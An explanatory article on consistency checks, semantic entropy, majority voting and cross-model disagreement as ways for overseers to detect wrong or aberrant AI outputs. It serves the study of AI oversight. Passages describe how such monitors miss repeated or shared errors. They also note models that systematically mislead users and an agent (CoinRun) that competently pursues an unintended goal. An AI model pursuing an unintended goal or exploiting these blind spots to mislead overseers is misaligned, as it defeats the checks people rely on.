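# Consistency checks and disagreement between models as ways to catch aberrant AI outputs

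## What can be checked when nobody knows the right answer

Consistency checks are ways to find faults in an AI system's output without knowing the correct output. An overseer (the person or program responsible for the system's work) asks the system the same question more than once, changes the question slightly, or asks a second system, and treats conflicting answers as a warning. Software engineers use a similar method called metamorphic testing, in which they run a program on related inputs and check whether the outputs are related in the way logic requires. Most current work on consistency checks concerns large language models, which are programs that learn from huge bodies of text to produce text, and that increasingly also write code and operate other software.

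These methods matter because, as models take on more complex tasks, people may lose the ability to verify the outputs efficiently and so to tell whether the models behave as intended. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) states this common worry, which researchers call the problem of scalable oversight. An *aberrant output* is any answer or action, not just a false statement, that departs from what the developers meant the system to do, whether because the system lacks knowledge, learned a mistake or is pursuing a wrong aim.

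*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses questions that have no available answer, such as "Will the share of Cavendish bananas in global exports fall below 50% by 2035?" Suppose a model puts the chance at 30%. Nobody can mark that reply right or wrong for years, and even in 2035 a single outcome will be weak evidence of whether 30% was a sensible estimate. The overseer can still work out what other answers the model should give if 30% is sound.

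### Four checks

The simplest check is *repeated sampling*, in which the overseer asks exactly the same question several times, each in a fresh conversation with randomness switched on. Replies of 30%, 28% and 33% give no cause for concern. Replies of 30%, 75% and 10% show that the first figure was largely due to chance. Each conversation has to be fresh because a model that can see its earlier reply may copy it. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* includes the same condition in its theory, where the verifier can return a model to an earlier state and the model keeps no memory of the previous run.

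In a *paraphrase check*, the overseer rewords the question without changing its meaning, and the two forecasts should match. Fluri and colleagues pair the banana question with "Before 2035, will the Cavendish's contribution to worldwide banana exports drop under 50%?" On a strict reading, "by 2035" and "before 2035" could differ, and such small differences are a recurring problem with paraphrases. Fluri and colleagues filtered theirs by hand and still concede that some pairs may describe different events.

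In a *counterfactual check*, the overseer changes one fact in the input and looks at whether the answer changes, or stays the same, as it should. If the prompt adds that a fungus destroys half of all Cavendish plantations in 2030, the chance that the Cavendish share falls below 50% should rise, or at least not fall. Fluri and colleagues apply the idea to bail decisions. They give a model a suspect's record, make the record worse (for example, by replacing a misdemeanour with a felony or adding prior crimes), and look for cases where the model now grants bail it had refused. Such a reversal shows that something has gone wrong, even if nobody knows the right decision in the original case. In a related check, the overseer also asks the opposite question. The chance that the Cavendish share falls below half and the chance that it does not must add up to 100%.

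The last check puts the same question to a different model, the *verifier model*. *Cross-model disagreement* is the degree to which the verifier's answers, or the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, conflict with the first model's answer. If one model gives 30% and the other 80%, the overseer has a reason to look closer but no reason yet to prefer either figure, since the verifier may be the one that is wrong.

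Fluri and colleagues state a general rule: if some inputs x₁, …, xₙ stand in a relation P, then the true answers y₁, …, yₙ must stand in a relation Q, even though nobody knows them. When a model's answers break Q, at least one of them is wrong, but the rule does not identify which. Answers that satisfy Q may still all be wrong. A program that printed "50%" for every question would pass the repeat, rewording and negation checks. It would also pass the fungus check, because its forecast never goes down.

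### Why one prompt yields several answers

Repeated sampling depends on a peculiarity of how language models write. A model produces text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

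Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the *temperature*, a setting that the user or the software chooses. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-service system has only four possible next tokens: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) and deny the request (−1.0). Only the temperature changes between rows of the table below. The last column gives the chance that two independent runs pick the same token, which is the sum of the squared probabilities in the row.

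| Temperature | Look up | Escalate | Clarify | Deny | Two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 0.47 |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 0.32 |

To choose a token, the software draws a number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.637 selects "look up", one from there up to 0.839 selects "escalate", and so on. The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next step. The numbers come from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic procedure that starts from a *random seed*. If nothing else changes, the same seed produces the same text, but a new seed may produce a different one.

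At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so most software takes the top-scoring token instead. Outputs from a commercial service often still vary at this setting. Hydari and Iqbal list causes that fixing the random seed doesn't remove, including the other requests the server processes in the same batch, rounding in the arithmetic, and changes of model version.

In the last column of the table, the same model with the same scores looks fairly steady at one temperature and erratic at another, so "the model agreed with itself" means little without the temperature. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled at temperature 1 and varied only the seed. They also drew one answer at temperature 0.1, as an estimate of the model's best answer, and marked that answer right or wrong.

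### When two answers count as the same

Software that compared answers letter by letter would report disagreement nearly everywhere. It would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers to a question about the capital of France. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens, and a great many of them mean the same thing.

The usual solution is *mutual entailment*, which counts two answers as having the same meaning if each implies the other. Farquhar and colleagues gave the language model GPT-3.5 the question and two of the sampled answers, and asked whether the first answer entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Then they asked the same with the answers swapped. The prompt has to include the question because an answer like "Paris" is not a claim on its own. Their program takes the sampled answers in turn and compares each with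 one member of every existing group. If the two entail each other, the answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one. From the groups they compute *semantic entropy*, which measures how spread out the model's answers are over distinct meanings.

The judging model sometimes treats different answers as the same, and sometimes treats compatible answers as different. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by the Oxford research group behind the study, describes a question about which organ encephalitis inflames. The system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer, which they are not in that context, and so missed a real disagreement. In another case, Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some replies gave 1 October 1998 and others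 only 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the program counted them as different answers and flagged a correct answer as doubtful. OATML reports that judging sameness is generally much easier for a model than answering the original question, which is why the method works, but advises users to inspect real examples from their own application first.

### Arbitrary, repeated and shared errors

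How much these checks can catch depends on the kind of error. Suppose a small town opened its library in 1912, and an overseer who does not know the year asks a model for it.

The error may be *arbitrary*. The model answers 1934, then 1908, then 1927, depending only on the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues call such wrong answers *confabulations*. In their example, a model given identical instructions sometimes named the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib, the protein variant KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D.

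The model may instead have learned from a local-history page with two digits swapped, and answer 1921 every time. This is a *repeated error*. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call it a "self-consistent error" in *Too Consistent to Detect* and define it strictly. They draw 15 samples at temperature 0.5, and all 15 must mean the same as the model's wrong main answer. If even one differs, the error counts as arbitrary. More samples would differ at a higher temperature, so the border between arbitrary and repeated errors depends partly on the experimenter's settings.

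Now suppose that an encyclopedia copied the swapped digits and both the model and its verifier learned from it. Both answer 1921, so the error is *shared*. Shared errors are usually repeated errors too, but asking a second model does not reveal them, as it can with other repeated errors. How common they are depends on which errors are counted. Tan and colleagues found that one model's repeated errors seldom recur in another, while *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which looked only at questions that both models got wrong, found that the two often give the same wrong answer.

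| Check | Arbitrary error | Repeated error | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | Usually a warning | No warning | No warning |
| Reword | Usually a warning | A warning if the error hangs on the wording | A warning if the error hangs on the wording |
| Alter a fact | Often a warning, hard to tell from noise | A warning if the answer fails to move as it should | A warning if the answer fails to move as it should |
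| Ask another model | Usually a warning | A warning if the verifier answers differently | No warning |

The entries for rewording follow a distinction in *SAC3* (2023), which used both rewordings and a second model. Some consistently wrong answers are specific to one question, perhaps because its phrasing is ambiguous, and rewording the question can change them. Others come from a particular model and its training, and only a different model is likely to contradict them.

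Altering a fact differs from the other checks because it tests how an answer depends on the facts given, which is only loosely connected with whether the original answer was true. Suppose the overseer tells the model that the town was founded in 1930 and asks again about the library. If the model answers 1921, before the town existed, the overseer learns that it handles the subject badly. But a model that first gave the correct year, 1912, could repeat it and fail in the same way, while a model that first gave a wrong year could change its answer to a plausible 1935 and pass.

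### Scoring a warning signal

To compare checks, researchers turn each one into a warning score and measure how well the score separates wrong answers from right ones. The standard measure is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

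Suppose an overseer asks five questions, repeats each ten times, and uses the number of repeats that contradict the main answer as the warning score. The two wrong answers score 7 and 3, and the three right answers score 4, 1 and 0. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one right answer, with the exception being the pair that scores 3 and 4. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

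If the wrong answer that scored 3 is replaced with a repeated error, which scores 0, the new answer ranks below the right answers that scored 4 and 1 and ties with the one that scored 0. A tie counts as half, so the total falls to 3.5 out of 6, or about 0.58, even though the check is the same and only the mix of errors has changed. An AUROC therefore describes how a check performs with a particular model and set of questions. It also doesn't determine what score should trigger an investigation. In the first version of the example, an overseer who wants to catch both wrong answers has to investigate all three answers that score 3 or more, one of which is right.

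### From wrong answers to aberrant behaviour

Nearly all the evidence on these checks concerns factual errors on questions where the experimenters have a reference answer. Applying these results to aberrant behaviour assumes that a system which departs from its purpose will contradict itself, or other models, much as a system that lacks a fact does. Farquhar and colleagues do not make this assumption. They state that their technique does not address models that are confidently wrong because their training objective systematically produces dangerous behaviour, or because they systematically mislead the user. They regard these as different mechanisms with similar symptoms. Fluri and colleagues are more hopeful. They suggest that consistency tests might one day expose dishonest answers, on the premise that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. This is somewhat plausible for long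 stories with many details to keep straight, but much less so for a model that gives one fixed false answer to one question.

The assumption is least reliable when a system is *off-distribution*, meaning that its inputs are unlike those it was trained on. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes two ways a system can fail there. It may become incompetent, or it may competently pursue a goal that nobody intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced the second kind of failure in game-playing neural networks, which are far simpler than language models. In their version of the game CoinRun, the agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the experimenters placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and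 ran to the end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before.

An overseer who reran that agent would see it run to the right every time. Moving the coin is a counterfactual check that exposes the fault, but someone has to suspect that the coin's position matters to think of moving it.

More recent work on language models points towards erratic failure. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's error into bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which changes. The samples, at least 30 for most questions, came from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and covered science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and a set of safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger models were not reliably less erratic. In the Qwen3 family, errors on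 easy questions became steadier as the models grew, while errors on the hardest questions stayed as erratic or became more so, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

This is fairly good news for an overseer who can only sample a model repeatedly, since asking again can catch failures that vary. However, the result comes from tasks with clear targets, and Hägele and colleagues believe that none of them involved a meaningfully mis-stated goal. They worry that if developers train a model on the wrong objective, the steady part of the error would come to dominate as models improve. Repeating a question would then produce the same unwanted behaviour every time.

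## What probability theory says about agreement and disagreement

When answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but answers that match may all be wrong, as with the library's opening year. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, builds a general method on this asymmetry. The method takes a summary of how several graders answered a test and works out which combinations of scores they could have.

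If two models answer ten yes/no questions and disagree on four, exactly one of them is wrong on each of those four, so at least one model has made two or more mistakes. An overseer who requires 90% accuracy then knows that at least one model has failed. If the models had agreed on all ten, their shared score could be anything from zero to ten. Corrada-Emmanuel's *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses such reasoning for alarms that give no false positives, though they don't identify which model failed or which answers are wrong.

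The alarms are also imprecise. In one of Corrada-Emmanuel's examples, GPT-4 and a group of researchers each judged 25 pairs of chatbot replies, choosing the better reply or declaring a tie. The counts of each verdict alone showed that at least one grader was right no more than about 46% of the time on at least one type of verdict. Measured against human experts, GPT-4 was right on only about 14% of the ties.

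Agreement between answers is evidence that they are correct only if wrong answers are less likely to agree than correct ones. The overseer therefore needs an assumption about how errors arise to learn anything from agreement.

### One model asked many times

An overseer draws an odd number of samples, K, on a question with two possible answers and accepts the majority answer. Each sample is right with probability p. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet analyzed this kind of vote among jurors, assuming that each juror errs independently of the others. Under the same assumption, the majority of three samples is right if all three or exactly two are right, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.7, this is 0.343 + 0.441, or 78.4%.

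Now add two samples to a vote of K = 2m + 1. They can change the result only if a single vote decided it. If the right answer was one vote ahead, two wrong samples overturn it, and if it was one behind, two right samples rescue it. The chance of a rescue minus the chance of an upset is the change in accuracy:

C(2m+1, m) × [p(1 − p)]^(m+1) × (2p − 1)

C(2m+1, m) is the number of ways to pick m samples out of 2m + 1. Every factor in the formula is positive except possibly the last, so each extra pair of samples helps if p is above one half and hurts if p is below it. At p = 0.7 the majority is right 92.2% of the time with 11 samples and 97.4% with 21. At p = 0.3 those figures are 7.8% and 2.6%. The wrong answer then wins nearly every vote, by about 70% to 30%, and an overseer who sees only the tally can't distinguish this from the case where p = 0.7.

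*Majority voting* results of this kind have a long literature. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that accuracy rises towards certainty when p is above one half. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, applies the result to AI systems and bounds how fast this happens. If p is above one half, the chance that the most common answer is wrong is at most

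exp(−2K(p − ½)²)

For p = 0.7, the bound guarantees an error below 1% with 58 samples. The bound is cautious, since summing the exact probabilities gives 31. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, symmetrically, if p is below one half, the chance that the majority is *right* shrinks at the same exponential rate.

Mouzouni's further claim that the vote fails whenever p is one half or less is true only when there are two possible answers. If a model answers 1912 in 40% of samples and scatters the other 60% evenly over six wrong years, 1912 still wins. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) give the general rule that the vote settles on whatever answer the model gives most often. They analysed 256 samples per problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, on 500 competition mathematics problems. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but the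 right answer was the most common one on 45%. According to *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025), the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap in probability between the two most likely answers, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number.

A model's average accuracy is a poor guide to which of these cases applies to a given question. Bay and Yearick also examined logs in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered grade-school maths problems 10,000 times each. On average, 77% of its samples were right, and the right answer appeared at least once for essentially every problem. The most common answer was right on only 87% of the problems, whereas Condorcet's theorem with p = 0.77 implies that the vote would be right practically always.

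Most jury theorems assume that voters are independent and competent, and Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, find a fundamental tension between these two premises. Sampling a model repeatedly is an example. Fresh samples on one fixed question are independent, or close to it, but the model may well be wrong more often than right on that question. If we average over many questions, the model looks competent, but its samples are no longer independent, because they tend to be right together on easy questions and wrong together on hard ones.

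For an overseer looking for errors, taking more samples only gives a better measurement of how often the model repeats itself. If a model gives an answer with probability 95%, ten samples will all return that answer about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), whether it is right or wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on hard science questions and found that, on most questions, a vote over 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample. It also found that neither the level of agreement in a few samples nor the spread of the model's token probabilities predicted which questions should go to a vote.

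### Setting the size of an answer set from labelled cases

Mouzouni deals with steady errors by having people check some of the answers. A statistical method called *conformal calibration* then uses the results to determine how many candidate answers the system should return. The software asks the model each of n calibration questions several times (ten in the main experiments), groups the answers that match, and ranks the groups by frequency. Each question's score is the rank of the first acceptable answer. The score is 1 if the most common answer is right, 2 if that answer is wrong but the second most common is right, and infinite if no sampled answer is right.

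The overseer then chooses a tolerable failure rate α. The software sorts the n scores from lowest to highest and sets M to the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For each new question, the system returns its M most common answers.

With 99 calibration questions and α = 10%, the cutoff is the 90th-lowest score. Suppose the most common answer was right on 82 questions, the second most common on 12, and neither on 5. The 90th score is then 2, so the system returns the two most common answers to every new question. If a new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th calibration score, in which case the set contains the right answer.

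The argument makes no assumption about p. If the model is consistently wrong on many questions, the scores rise and the set grows. Mouzouni also defines a *reliability level*, the number of calibration questions on which the most common answer was right, divided by n + 1. In the example it is 82/100, so the overseer can expect the top answer alone to be right roughly 82% of the time.

A person has to supply the labels, and Mouzouni suggests doing so by marking the top answer right or wrong in 50 to 100 spot checks. That is enough for the reliability level, but to find M when it is larger than 1, the checker has to continue down the list until an acceptable answer appears. Fifty checks also give a fairly rough figure. If the top answer is right 90% of the time, the measured share will typically be off by about four percentage points by chance.

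More importantly, the calibration questions have to be *exchangeable* with the later ones, meaning that their order carries no information, as when both are random draws from one pool. A model update breaks this condition. So does calibrating on questions people can check and then relying on the result for questions they can't, which are the ones that make oversight difficult. The guarantee is also an average over questions, so the overseer can't use it to determine which answer in a set is right, or whether a particular set contains the right answer.

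Mouzouni tested the method on five benchmarks with α = 10%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, GPT-4.1 reached a reliability level of 94.6%, and a single answer per question was enough to meet the 90% target. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the returned sets contained a working program only 70.7% of the time. None of the model's 20 samples passed the tests on 26.8% of the tasks, and no selection from the samples can include a program that the model never wrote. In theory M becomes infinite in such cases, which would tell the overseer that no finite set is good enough. In the experiment M stayed at 2, because the software sorted programs into just two groups, those that passed the tests and those that failed. This grouping also relied on a check of correctness that many overseers don't have. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the paper reports coverage of 83.8% in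 one place and 98.0% in another for what appears to be the same set-up, so I wouldn't

 lean on either figure.

In the same experiments, drawing more samples soon stopped reducing errors much. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1's top answer was wrong on 6.4% of questions with one sample, 4.6% with ten and still 4.6% with twenty. On HumanEval, the error rate fell only from 35.4% with one sample to 34.1% with twenty.

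### Several models and a shared cause of error

Repeated samples from one model reveal only the uncertainty within that model. Comparing its answers with a second model's can reveal uncertainty between models, but how much it reveals depends on whether the models fail on the same questions.

If three models each get 10% of yes/no questions wrong and their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.1³ = 0.1% of questions and all three are right on 0.9³ = 72.9%. They are therefore unanimous on 73.0% of questions, and a unanimous answer is wrong about 0.14% of the time (0.1/73.0). When one model is wrong, the other two both repeat its error with probability 0.1² = 1%, so at least one of them disagrees with it 99% of the time.

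Now let 5% of questions fool all three models, perhaps because they learned from the same mistaken source. Each model still errs on 10% of questions overall, so its error rate e on the remaining 95% must satisfy 0.05 + 0.95e = 0.10, which gives e ≈ 0.0526. If errors on those remaining questions are independent, then:

- all three are wrong on 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526³ ≈ 5.01% of questions;
- all three are right on 0.95 × 0.9474³ ≈ 80.78%;
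- a unanimous answer is wrong with probability 5.01/(5.01 + 80.78) ≈ 5.8%;
- one model's errors go unchallenged with probability 5.01/10 ≈ 50%, so only about half of them meet a dissent.

| | Independent errors | 5% of questions fool all three |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Unanimous answers | 73.0% | 85.8% |
| Unanimous answers that are wrong | 0.14% | 5.8% |
| One model's errors that meet a dissent | 99% | 50% |
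| First model wrong, given any dissent | 37% | 35% |

Unanimous answers are about forty times as likely to be wrong, but an overseer without an answer key would see only that the models agree more often, which looks like an improvement. Checking the disputed answers wouldn't help much either, because the first model is wrong in about the same share of disputes in both cases (last row). To notice the difference, the overseer has to check some of the unanimous answers.

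Philosophers have studied the same problem in juries. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that Condorcet's independence assumption requires the true state of the world to be the latest common cause of all the votes. In a courtroom, the latest common cause is usually the evidence, which every juror has seen. If that evidence is misleading, adding jurors who see it too doesn't correct the resulting error. The lecture slides *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises* include common causes unrelated to the truth of the matter. For language models, an ambiguous question could be one, since it can lead every model to the same misreading.

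### The effective number of opinions

When the models give numerical estimates, such as forecasts of the Cavendish banana's market share, the overseer can average them, and a simple formula gives the cost of shared errors. Let each of n estimates have an error with average zero and variance σ², and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of the average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

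[nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of m independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of independent opinions:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

With r = 0.4, ten models are equivalent to 10/4.6 ≈ 2.2 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to about 2.5. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. The formula comes from survey sampling, where several people from one household reveal less about a population than the same number of strangers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies it to panels of language models that act as judges, and assumes that every pair has the same correlation. Bay and Yearick show that this assumption isn't needed for averages, because the mean correlation over all pairs gives the same result.

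*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found correlations of this size among nine model judges. The mean was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found the same problem in numerical estimates, where different small models tend to err in the same direction on the same questions.

The formula is exact for averages but not for votes or unanimous agreement. In the example with the shared blind spot, the correlation between any two models' errors is about 0.47, so the three are equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. But pairwise correlation does not determine how often all three fail at once. With the same error rates and correlation, all three could be wrong on anywhere from about 0.5% to 5.3% of questions, depending on whether they fail in pairs or all together. An overseer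 therefore has to measure how often unanimous answers are wrong to know how much weight to give them.

### How many warnings are real

A check that catches most errors can still produce mostly false alarms if errors are rare. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a check flags 80% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones, it will flag 16 wrong outputs and 98 right ones. Only about 14% of the flagged outputs are then wrong.

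In general, with error rate b, catch rate h and false-alarm rate f, the share of flagged outputs that are wrong is

bh / [bh + (1 − b)f]

A check that either flags an output or doesn't, with the catch and false-alarm rates above, has an AUROC of 0.85. Neither the AUROC nor the two rates depend on how common errors are, so a check with a high AUROC can still produce warnings that are 86% false alarms. Those warnings can still be useful, because reviewing the 114 flagged outputs finds 16 of the 20 errors, while reviewing 114 outputs at random would find about two. Of the 886 unflagged outputs, 4 are wrong, which is less than 0.5%.

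The ratio of false alarms to real catches is much higher when aberrant outputs are rare, and the most serious kinds may be rare. If one output in 10,000 is aberrant and the catch and false-alarm rates stay the same, the overseer gets about 1,250 false alarms for every real catch.

Running a second check on the outputs flagged by the first can remove many false alarms. If the second check has the same detection and false-alarm rates and errs independently of the first, it flags about 13 of the 16 wrong outputs and 10 of the 98 right ones, so more than half of the remaining warnings are real. But the two checks may raise false alarms for the same reason. For example, a question with two correct answers can make one model contradict itself and two models contradict each other. When false alarms share a cause like this, the second check will repeat many of them.

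## Experiments with repeated sampling from one model

To use repeated sampling as a warning, an overseer has to turn multiple replies into a score. This is easy when the replies are dates but harder when they are whole passages, because two biographies of the same person can agree on the birthplace, conflict on the career, and each include details the other omits. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) handles this by scoring a passage one sentence at a time.

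SelfCheckGPT checks a passage by sampling 20 more from the same model, with the same prompt, at temperature 1. For each sentence of the original, it estimates how poorly each new passage supports that sentence, then averages the 20 results to get the sentence's score. If the model learned about the person described in training, the new passages should repeat the same facts, and the score will be near 0. Invented facts should differ from one passage to the next, which pushes the score towards 1. The method needs only text, so it also works on models whose owners don't disclose token probabilities.

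For the test, GPT-3 (text-davinci-003, a leading model at the time) wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Human annotators read all 1,908 sentences and found something false in 73% of them. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of comparing a sentence with the new passages:

| Comparison | Finding false sentences | Finding true sentences |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT judges whether the new passage supports the sentence | 93.4 | 67.1 |
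| A small model estimates the chance that the new passage contradicts it | 92.5 | 66.1 |
| The sentence's rarest word, counted over all the passages | 85.6 | 58.5 |
| Multiple-choice questions about the sentence, answered from each passage | 84.3 | 48.1 |
| Similarity to the closest sentence in the new passage | 82.0 | 44.2 |
| *GPT-3's own token probabilities, averaged (no resampling)* | 83.2 | 54.0 |
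| *Random order* | 73.0 | 27.0 |

These figures are areas under the precision-recall curve, not AUROCs. This area is roughly the average share of flagged sentences that are false as the overseer works down the list from the most suspicious. A random order therefore scores 73, because 73% of the sentences were false. Scoring each sentence by GPT-3's probability for its least likely token, which takes less compute than resampling, gave 87.5 on false sentences, above three of the five resampling variants.

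The score of 93.4 is also partly due to passages that GPT-3 had completely made up. When Manakul and colleagues excluded those passages and looked only for sentences that were entirely false, the best variant scored 53.2, against 29.7 for a random order. Comparing the sentences with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the score to 65.3, but had made almost no difference on the easier task (93.6).

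The best variant needs about 160 calls to ChatGPT to check one passage, because it compares each of about eight sentences with 20 new passages. Using four new passages instead of 20 only lowered the correlation between the method's scores for whole passages and the annotators' scores from 0.78 to 0.76.

### How semantic entropy works

SelfCheckGPT has a weakness with long texts, which is that a new passage may simply leave out a true fact, and the best variant then counts the fact as unsupported. Semantic entropy avoids most of this by starting from short answers to a single question. Farquhar and colleagues draw ten answers and put those that entail each other into the same group. The program then assigns each group C a probability P(C) and computes

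SE = −Σ P(C) ln P(C)

The result is in *nats*, the unit of entropy that goes with the natural logarithm.

In the *discrete* version, P(C) is just the share of the samples that fall into the group. Suppose an overseer asks ten times when the town's library opened, and six answers give 1912, three give 1921 and one gives 1934. Then

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

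If all ten answers give the same year, they form one group with probability 1, so the entropy is ln 1 = 0. If they give ten different years, the entropy is ln 10 ≈ 2.30, the maximum for ten samples.

The entropy would still be 0.90 if six answers gave 1921 and three gave 1912. The score is a property of the question, and it indicates that the model's answer depends heavily on chance.

If all ten answers gave 1912 in different words, a program that skipped the grouping would compute an entropy of 2.30, the same as if the model had given ten different years.

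The full version replaces the counts with the model's token probabilities. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the program adds up these products within each group. This penalizes long answers. Four tokens with probability 0.5 each give 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06, while eight give only 0.004, so a group of short answers would outweigh a group of long ones. Farquhar and colleagues correct for length by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities, which is equivalent to a probability of 0.5 in both cases, and then rescale the groups so that their probabilities add up to 1. They acknowledge that this correction has little theoretical justification. The discrete version doesn't need it and performed about as well in their experiments, so an overseer who sees only text can use the discrete version with little loss in performance.

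### The 2024 *Nature* study

The main experiment used five sets of questions, on trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), life sciences (BioASQ), real Google searches (NQ-Open) and elementary arithmetic (SVAMP). All five are in English, so the results may not carry over to languages with little training data. Six models answered 400 questions from each set, using a single sentence per answer: LLaMA 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. Farquhar and colleagues withheld any passage supplied with a question that contained the answer, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they could see it. GPT-4 marked each model's low-temperature answer against the reference answer.

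They compared semantic entropy with three other warning scores. *Naive entropy* measures the spread over wordings, with the same correction for length. To compute *P(True)*, they showed the model its own sampled answers and asked whether the main answer was true, after giving it up to 20 worked examples with the correct verdicts. *Embedding regression* is a simple classifier trained on marked answers to predict whether an answer is right from the model's internal state.

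Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and collection, the AUROCs were:

| Warning score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy was higher for the wrong answer than for the right one in roughly four out of five pairs. The average of this rate, known as AUROC, stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes. P(True) improved as the models grew, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that it might become more competitive with very capable models on familiar subjects. Their test can't show whether it does, because all six models are now several generations old. The classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different collection than its test questions, a problem semantic entropy avoids because it has no training stage.

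The method targets only confabulations, but the experiment counted every wrong answer as an error, including mistakes that a model had learned from its training data and would repeat in every sample. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard the AUROC as a lower bound on how well the method finds confabulations. An overseer who wants to catch all errors can't treat it as a lower bound, because the repeated mistakes are also errors the method should catch.

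They also infer that arbitrary errors make up a large share of real errors, because semantic entropy, which is suited only to arbitrary errors, beat a trained classifier that can in principle detect other kinds too. This evidence is suggestive but not very strong, since the classifier may have lost because it had too few training examples (400 per collection).

### Checking the claims in a longer answer

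A biography contains many claims, so two samples may agree on only some of them. Resampling it sentence by sentence doesn't solve the problem, because the model may describe the person's family in one sample and their profession in the next, in which case the samples differ without conflicting.

Farquhar and colleagues instead use a language model to split the biography into separate claims and write, for each claim, six questions it might answer. For a claim that a woman founded the town's library in 1912, one question might be "In what year did she found the library?" The original model answers each question three times, and the program computes the semantic entropy of those three answers together with the original claim. The claim's score is the average entropy over its six questions.

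Discrete semantic entropy was tested on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, of which 45 were false. Discrete semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than both a version of P(True) and asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. However, when more than the most doubtful 20% of claims were withheld, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True).

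Most of the procedure's mistakes came from poorly aimed questions, which sometimes missed the obvious point of a claim. The procedure is also slow, because it requires 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 for the whole test. The test was small, with one model and 45 false claims.

### Reducing the cost

Even for a short answer, generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. The program then compares their meanings. If all ten agree, nine comparisons are enough. If all ten differ, the program compares each new answer with every earlier one, which makes 45 comparisons and up to 90 calls to the judging model, because entailment has to hold in both directions.

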